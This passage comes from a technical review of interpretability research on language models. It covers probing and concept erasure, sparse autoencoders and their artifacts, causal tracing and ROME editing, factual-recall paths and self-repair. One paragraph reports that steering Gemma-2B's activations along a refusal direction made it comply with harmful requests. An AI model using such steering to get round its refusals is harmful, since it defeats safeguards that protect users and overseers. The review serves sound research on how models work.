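To test whether later layers use the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. The results often disagree with the probes. In BERT, linear probes for parts of speech work best in the earlier layers. But when Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase this information from one layer at a time, the effect on word prediction was mild until layer 8 and greatest in layer 11. With INLP, another erasure method, the effect peaked at layer 6, but INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, so this peak could reflect damage to other information.

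Erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B at once raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that something in the few erased dimensions affects the model's predictions, but parts of speech may not account for the whole effect. In Pythia 6.9B, the same erasure raised the loss to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from ignoring context and guessing tokens by their frequency. A model that had lost only grammatical categories should do better than that, so the erasure probably disrupted other processing as well.

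Kumar and colleagues tested whether models use these directions by replacing the part of an activation that lay along a fitted curve with its average. Removing all the probe directions lowered accuracy on the arithmetic problems by 12.6 percentage points on average, and removing only the curve's directions, of which there were at most five, lowered it by 7.7. For the main quantities in written arithmetic, removing the curve's directions had a clear effect on the correct answer's score in 46 percent of cases. A concept's own curves had such effects no more often than inherited ones. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four criteria: the concept was decodable, its shape was well supported, the shape was its own rather than inherited, and the concept influenced the output. The models may still use the concepts in the other cases, because each intervention affected only one layer at one token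 and the same information could be present elsewhere.

A direction can also influence a model while failing as a detector. Karlekar and colleagues tested a previously published refusal direction for Gemma-2B on 400 new prompts, half of them harmful. As a probe for harmful requests, it was right exactly half the time. A score of exactly 50 percent on balanced data may mean that the threshold was in the wrong place, so the direction could still have ranked the prompts correctly. Changing activations along it was nevertheless very effective at making the model refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. Shah and colleagues found that pushing activations along the main direction of their harmfulness probes nearly eliminated unsafe responses on 100 harmful prompts, but removing the whole subspace only changed the share of safe responses from 89 to 91 percent. Adding a vector can take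 activations well outside their usual range, so it can have a large effect even if the model normally relies little on that direction.

The most convincing experiments replace the activations in one subspace with those from another prompt, then compare the effect with that of replacing everything outside the subspace. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with prompts that demonstrate a factual relation through examples. In a corrupted prompt, the examples no longer fit a single relation, so Llama-3-8B answers less accurately. Restoring 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from the clean prompt recovered 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting the subspace from a different relation pushed the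 answers toward that relation. The information about which relation to apply is therefore concentrated in a subspace that has less than 2 percent of the dimensions but still spans about 70 directions.

A similar experiment in *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) is harder to interpret. Yuan and Su expressed 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection, in six forms that included English, Python and mathematical notation. They averaged each concept's activations over all the forms and kept the ten main directions along which the 18 averages differ. When they replaced the values along only these ten directions with values from another form of the same concept, 90 to 96 percent of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same, compared with 44 to 56 percent when they replaced the entire activation. This is consistent with the ten directions representing the concept independently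 of its form, but the output would also stay the same if the model didn't use those directions. Better evidence comes from removing the ten directions, which disrupted the output.

Even a successful replacement may not identify the subspace that produced the model's original answer, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The inserted values can steer the answer by activating a pathway that the model would not have used on its own.

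## What sparse autoencoders show and what they build in

Probes find directions only for concepts that someone has already labeled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to find a model's directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The number of latents for a concept depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE, so they can't assume that the latents match the features the model uses and count them to measure how distributed the concept is.

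### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an estimate of x:

z = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one latent. The function σ sets many entries of z to zero. In the original design, σ is a ReLU and training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢzᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the latents' total activation, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The columns of D must have length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

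The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small, so newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and penalizes L0, the average number of latents active per token.

All these designs impose sparsity through training. A TopK SAE with k = 64 uses at most 64 latents for any vector, including random noise, so finding only 64 active latents on a prompt about France is no evidence that the model represents France sparsely. Accurate reconstruction from a few latents is better evidence, but a big enough dictionary can achieve that on any data. In the extreme case, an SAE with one latent for every vector in its dataset could reconstruct each vector from a single latent.

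In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The mean squared error fell from 2.72 with the smallest SAE to 1.14 with the largest, while the number of active latents per token rose only from 35 to 44. It is less clear what the additional latents represent.

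### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, several latents for narrower concepts often replace a single latent for a broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One SAE had two latents for tokens that start with the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Another dictionary could represent "starts with L" with a single latent. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the narrower pair may be more useful.

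Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most such tokens but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a different latent is active, one that responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it is about five times as active on this token as the main latent is on others, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting it to zero changed the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did, and this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it.

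The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular unit vectors p and c, so that the activation for "short" is p + c and the activation for other S words is p. An SAE with one latent for each vector needs both latents for "short", at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the second latent instead has direction (p + c)/√2, it can represent "short" alone with activation √2, at a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent can then use p − c as its encoder direction, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the smaller penalty gives the second a lower loss.

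Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy dataset with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one but still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. Absorption therefore doesn't require a language model, only concepts that form a hierarchy. Most factual knowledge is hierarchical. For example, every mention of Paris is also a mention of a city.

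A linear probe reads "starts with S" along a single direction, but the SAE splits the concept between one general latent and a separate latent for each word that has absorbed it. When few latents are active at a time, a first-letter latent tends to be right when it is active but misses many words, and allowing more active latents reduces the misses but increases false alarms. No sparsity setting matched the probe, and absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested. The newer Matryoshka SAE is designed to reduce absorption by requiring smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

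### Latents that combine concepts

Larger dictionaries can also merge unrelated concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Training favors the nine-latent solution because it is sparser. "Square" then takes three latents instead of one, even though the model is the same.

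To test whether this happens in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, so they must have captured something the smaller SAE had missed. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE has a latent for the phrase "make sure" that has no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, which has 768 latents. The smallest SAE reconstructs activations especially poorly when that latent is active. Other latents raised the error because they duplicated information. Some of these resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would.

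"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trains a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

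This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided into smaller parts. It doesn't show that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts, because a meta-SAE is also an SAE and would return a short list of parts for any set of directions. The parts also account for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45 percent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit each task and still think SAEs may be useful.

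### The same data with a different seed

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to a latent in the other, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

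In Pythia-160M, 42 percent of 32,768 latents were shared between SAEs, compared with 30 percent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore probably misses interpretable directions that another would find.

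The 0.7 threshold is strict. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so two latents with a cosine of 0.5 are far more similar than chance but would still count as different. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90 percent of latents shared.

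Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defense of SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear with a new seed. The average was about 75 percent, but most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, probably in part because the study compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were often tied to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

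Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in similar subspaces. This could happen if the SAEs represent the same information along different axes. For example, many different sets of latents could cover the two-dimensional circle of weekdays. The model would then determine the number of dimensions but not the choice of latents. But the subspace's effective dimension was about 60 percent of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable latents, so this explanation only slightly narrows down where any particular piece of information is located.

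The standard quality scores don't measure whether a dictionary is reproducible, and two dictionaries can score almost equally well with few latents in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's, and single latents predicted chosen concepts about as well.

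### Latents in a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each SAE, then tested how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which the latents were active. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for random models as for trained ones. The descriptions were close to useless in a control where a token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

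Text is already sparse because any given word is absent from most positions. A network with random weights may preserve this sparsity if it represents each word consistently. An SAE trained on such a network could well have a latent for the token "Paris", although the network has no knowledge of France. A latent with a clear description is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

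In trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as latents for more abstract concepts would, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite two results more favorable to SAEs. Description scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random versions. The researchers conclude that random networks should be a routine control, but accept that some latents reflect learned computation.

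### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Another way to evaluate latents is to test whether they help with a task that has known answers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) does this with 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

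Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. To build an SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic probe on them. They compared SAE probes with five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

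With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probes would win by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose a method for each dataset as someone without the test data would have to, by picking the one with the best validation score. They then recorded its test score. They did this first with only the ordinary methods available and then with SAE probes added, and they call it the "quiver of arrows" test. It doesn't work when the validation data are unreliable, so for mislabeled or shifted data they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

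| Condition | What they varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No average improvement |
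| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

The hard conditions should have favored SAEs, because a few meaningful latents ought to be easier to learn from than thousands of raw coordinates. In one failure, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations of the prompts. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

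Latents helped uncover problems in the datasets. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with a quarter of the labels. Another latent detected text by ChatGPT because it responded to periods, and the AI-written samples more often ended with one. An ordinary logistic probe led to the same discoveries, but the grammar latent was right considerably more often than the probe on the mislabeled sentences.

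An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that combine information from all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar advantage on 60 datasets. These multi-token SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for last-token SAE probes. Their win rate fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. Gallifant and colleagues later reported a positive result for multi-token SAE probes, but they too compared them only with single-token baselines.

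Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point, not a rejection of SAEs, and point out that even a model's true features might make probing only slightly easier. Their results also bear on how many units a concept takes. Probes using 128 latents did better on average than probes using 16, but they didn't improve on ordinary methods such as logistic regression, which reads a concept along one direction. A concept that needs many latents may therefore need only one direction.

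### Does a latent for answerability exist?

The "living room" latent was tied to one language. Abstract concepts might be even harder to capture with a single latent, since they take different forms in different contexts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, to find these latents, then tested them on four other datasets. One contained equations with known or unknown variables, and another contained questions about the age of either a celebrity or an unknown person.

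On SQuAD, the best latents in layer 31 of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model were about 80 percent accurate, and a linear probe was about 90 percent accurate. Both were unreliable on the other datasets, although several latents and the probe did well on equations. A few latents were fairly accurate on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

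Heindrich and colleagues found good latents in layer 20 for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. They think this shows some potential for SAEs and suspect that feature splitting is part of the reason the search missed these latents. The model might also have no general concept of answerability, only separate signals for a missing variable and an unfamiliar name. These experiments don't show whether the SAE split one concept or the researchers grouped several under one word.

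### Latents and neurons for facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence for sparse autoencoders on factual knowledge. It compares their latents with knowledge neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B by removing the most active or highest-scoring units for each fact and measuring the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer. In the 2B model, removing latents of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by 85 percent, while removing neurons lowered it by 45 percent. In the 9B model, the drops were 84 and 43 percent. Removing one latent lowered the probability by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron.

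They also had GPT-4o-mini predict each unit's activations from a description. The predictions' correlation with the real activations was about 0.6 for the latents and below 0.2 for the neurons. They then used latents to erase private facts from the models. They report that this succeeded more often than neuron-based methods, carried over better to rephrased questions and did less damage to other abilities.

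These results suggest that latents are more useful than neurons for intervening on facts, but they are weaker evidence that facts are stored in fewer units than the neuron studies suggested. A residual-stream latent can summarize the output of many neurons in every earlier layer, so removing it should do more than silencing one of those neurons. The researchers also silenced a neuron by setting only its activation to zero, but removed a latent by replacing the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction minus that latent. The drop therefore includes any damage from the reconstruction itself. And the most active latent on a prompt about Ireland may represent Ireland, in which case removing it would disrupt every fact about the country.

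Latents of the MLP activations make a fairer comparison because they describe the same layer as the neurons. Removing them lowered the probability by 73 percent in the 2B model. The same procedure lowered it by 45 percent with directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main axes of variation, and by 5 percent with random directions. This suggests that SAEs find directions in the neuron activations that matter for recall, although damage from reconstruction may still contribute to the drop.

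Other studies are less favorable to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which latents were worse than neurons at separating different facts about places, and another in which clamping latents worked less well than existing methods for removing knowledge of bioweapons. Ye and colleagues found neurons nearly as interpretable as latents, unlike Chen and colleagues, who found a large gap.

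### A shovel and a yellow shovel

If each active latent stood for one property, adding a property should add latents and leave the existing ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the bare noun switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

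Some of these losses may be legitimate. For example, a latent could represent that the noun directly follows "a", which is no longer true in "a yellow shovel". A TopK SAE also limits how many latents can be active, so new ones have to displace old ones. But the losses also occurred in SAEs without a fixed limit, and sufficiently wide SAEs trained on artificial data mostly kept the latents of both features when the researchers combined the features.

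Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent replaces the one for "shovel", is the main reason latents disappear, because Matryoshka SAEs lost them in much the same way. They also think interference from the adjective is not enough to explain the size of the effect. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of those fell to around zero at the layer where they disappeared, without becoming strongly negative. The information may therefore still be available to the model elsewhere, but the latents active at one layer are an unreliable list of what the model represents about a shovel.

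The same question arises for circuits, which researchers can build from latents as well as neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same units recur across examples, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but had little specificity. Circuits of neurons were specific, but typically only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit recurred in at least half the examples. Preliminary results indicate that circuits of latents are not both consistent and specific either.

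### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE describes only the part of the activation that it reconstructs. Researchers often measure how much it misses by replacing the activations with the reconstruction and reporting the share of the model's performance that survives. For the largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained, this share was 98 percent. Scores on this scale tend to look high because zero percent corresponds to setting the whole activation vector to zero, which is extremely destructive. If that raised the loss by 7 nats, recovering 98 percent would still leave the loss 0.14 nats too high. Many experiments on latents avoid this drop in performance by adding the reconstruction error back in, as Chanin and colleagues did, so the model they test still relies on the part that the SAE doesn't explain.

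In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict this error from the original activation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. We would expect this if the dictionary lacked some of the model's directions, because the missing part of an activation would then be its projection onto them. Larger dictionaries had less error of this kind, presumably because they had learned more of the directions.

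The rest of the error, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in size in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs trained on it had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents, from which Engels and colleagues infer that it contains fewer undiscovered linear features. Choosing better activations for the existing latents reduced it only slightly, so a poor encoder is not the main cause. Predictions from the SAEs of earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that sparse dictionaries could still capture some of it.

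Both parts raised the model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size. An earlier study had found that SAE errors do more harm than random changes of the same size, which seemed to suggest that SAEs discard something especially important. Engels and colleagues recount that follow-up work weakened that conclusion, because the difference disappeared when researchers compared the errors with changes in the direction of another real activation.

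Knowledge of rare facts is especially likely to be in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. A latent for a concept that appears on one token in a million can lower the average squared error by at most a millionth of the squared length of the concept's vector, so training an SAE with a limited number of latents tends to favor more common concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found that whether an SAE had learned a latent for a particular city, animal or chemical element depended predictably on how often it appeared in the data. An SAE may therefore have a latent for Paris and none for a small village, even if the model represents both in the same way.

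## What interventions on factual recall show

Researchers test which parts of a model it relies on to recall a fact by changing its activations or weights and checking whether the answer changes. The first experiments suggested that facts are stored in a narrow band of MLP layers. Researchers later found more than one route to the same fact, and evidence that the components a model uses depend on the form of the question.

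### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally ("Seattle") and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
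3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again but put back one recorded activation, at one layer and one token.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures the effect of that activation. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

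Restoring the stream doesn't show which weights supplied the answer, so Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Recovering the answer from the lowest layers must therefore require the MLPs in between. They hypothesized that these middle MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

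Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), puts this to use by treating the output matrix W of one MLP as an associative memory. The key k* is the layer's vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over texts that end with the subject. An optimizer then searches for a value v* that makes the model say "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. ROME stores the new pair by changing the matrix to

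Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C records how keys vary and correlate across ordinary text. The edited matrix Ŵ maps k* exactly to v*, because Ŵk* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times k*ᵀC⁻¹k, so the more a fact's key overlaps with k* by this measure, the more the edit disturbs that fact. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time.

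Like the failed synonym edits described earlier, this doesn't show where the old fact was stored, because v* is optimized to make the rest of the network produce the new answer.

### Three steps of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information about the subject and the relation reaches the last token of a prompt. For prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked the last token from attending to earlier tokens in a window of adjacent layers. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore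 seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

They also examined what information the subject's last token holds by the time attention reads it. They applied the unembedding to the residual stream at that token, took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the average embedding of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 percent in GPT-J. Zeroing the MLP or attention outputs of ten layers at a time showed that the early MLPs add most of this information.

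In the resulting account, early MLPs enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation reaches the last token, and attention heads there use that information to extract the right attribute. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions. The heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights, so MLPs may not be the only place where a model stores a fact.

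The roles of attention and MLP layers also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models but finds that recall depends more on attention in models based on Qwen. Enrichment isn't simply cumulative in every model either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the stream and found an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. If the two additions have equal length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Llama 3 and Gemma show this pattern, but GPT-2, one of the models behind the three-step account, doesn't. In models that do, a layer may partly remove an attribute that the previous layer wrote.

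### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of several layers, then used ROME to edit each of those layers and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer.

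The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. The average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter more. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variance. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to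 restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

The researchers' tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same stream, an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. Tracing and editing therefore measure different things. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, and a large tracing effect shows that activations there carry information about it. Neither result rules out other layers that could do the same.

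### The shortest route from a name to a fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process an entity's name before a model can answer a question about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly. Their method combines two operations, which they illustrate with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

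The lock operation finds the layer after which the entity's tokens need no further processing. It copies the residual stream at those tokens after a given layer into every later layer, so that further processing there has no effect. The path ends at the earliest layer where the model still answers "German" under this lock. On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

The isolate operation tests which of the layers up to that point are needed. It uses a second run on a prompt with a different answer, such as the same question about Bill Gates. To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers feed Merkel's embedding straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. The skipped layers receive the activations for Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need the skipped layers, even though they now carry information that favors "English".

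A greedy search builds the path by jumping as far ahead as possible at each step. In the Merkel example, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, but a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump reached layer 8. The resulting paths are minimal in the sense that every layer on them is needed, though a shorter path might still exist. Their mean length was 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. Excluding the embedding, the paths use about five of Llama's 32 layers and seven of Qwen's 36.

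These facts therefore usually need several layers but not most of them. The "non-contiguous" in the title applies more to Qwen, where 78.6 percent of paths skip at least one layer, than to Llama, where 33.1 percent do. A layer on a path may only prepare the name for a later layer, for example by combining "Angela" with "Merkel", rather than store part of the fact. The last token still passes through every layer, so attention heads at that position could supply part of the answer from their own weights.

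The researchers inserted the vector from the end of the path into all later layers and gave every earlier layer the other entity's activations. The answer stayed the same for 55.5 percent of Llama's paths and 44 percent of Qwen's. In the remaining cases, the answer also depended on activations from earlier points on the path, probably because later tokens use the entity's representation before it is finished.

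### A second route

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search but allowed paths to end at any layer. This produced a different path for 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. The alternatives were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other gave a third path that also worked.

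Two paths can share layers, so a second path is not necessarily a complete backup. But when an alternative path skips a layer on the original path, the experiment shows that the model can get the answer without that layer's processing of the entity. The greedy search can miss paths, so it probably underestimates how many exist.

The depth of the alternatives depends on what the skipped layers are given. When the researchers gave them a copy of the entity's own earlier representation instead of another person's activations, path lengths changed little, but the alternatives ended around layers 18 and 21. The researchers suspect that another person's activations introduce conflicting information, which forces the model to compute the attribute earlier to override it.

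The researchers themselves caution that the model may never use these alternatives in a normal run. The alternatives could be remnants of training that produce the answer only when someone routes the activations through them. The experiment shows that the layers can compute the fact in another way, but not that the model keeps a working backup.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that tracing fails to predict editing because recall follows multi-step paths, and an edit could succeed at any necessary step, not only where the model stores the fact. This is probably not the whole explanation, because ROME also worked at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, far past where the paths end in Llama and Qwen. Overriding explains those late edits better, although this comparison is between different models.

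### What happens when a component is missing

Removing a component is a more direct way to look for backups. This often lowers the correct answer's score by less than the component contributed to it, because later components partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair.

Self-repair is measured by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the component's output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct token through the unembedding. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is removed and the outputs of later components are allowed to change in response. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

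McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate for the loss of an attention layer during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training, so dropout cannot explain this compensation.

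The 70 percent does not measure redundancy alone, because self-repair has at least three causes and only one of them involves a backup.

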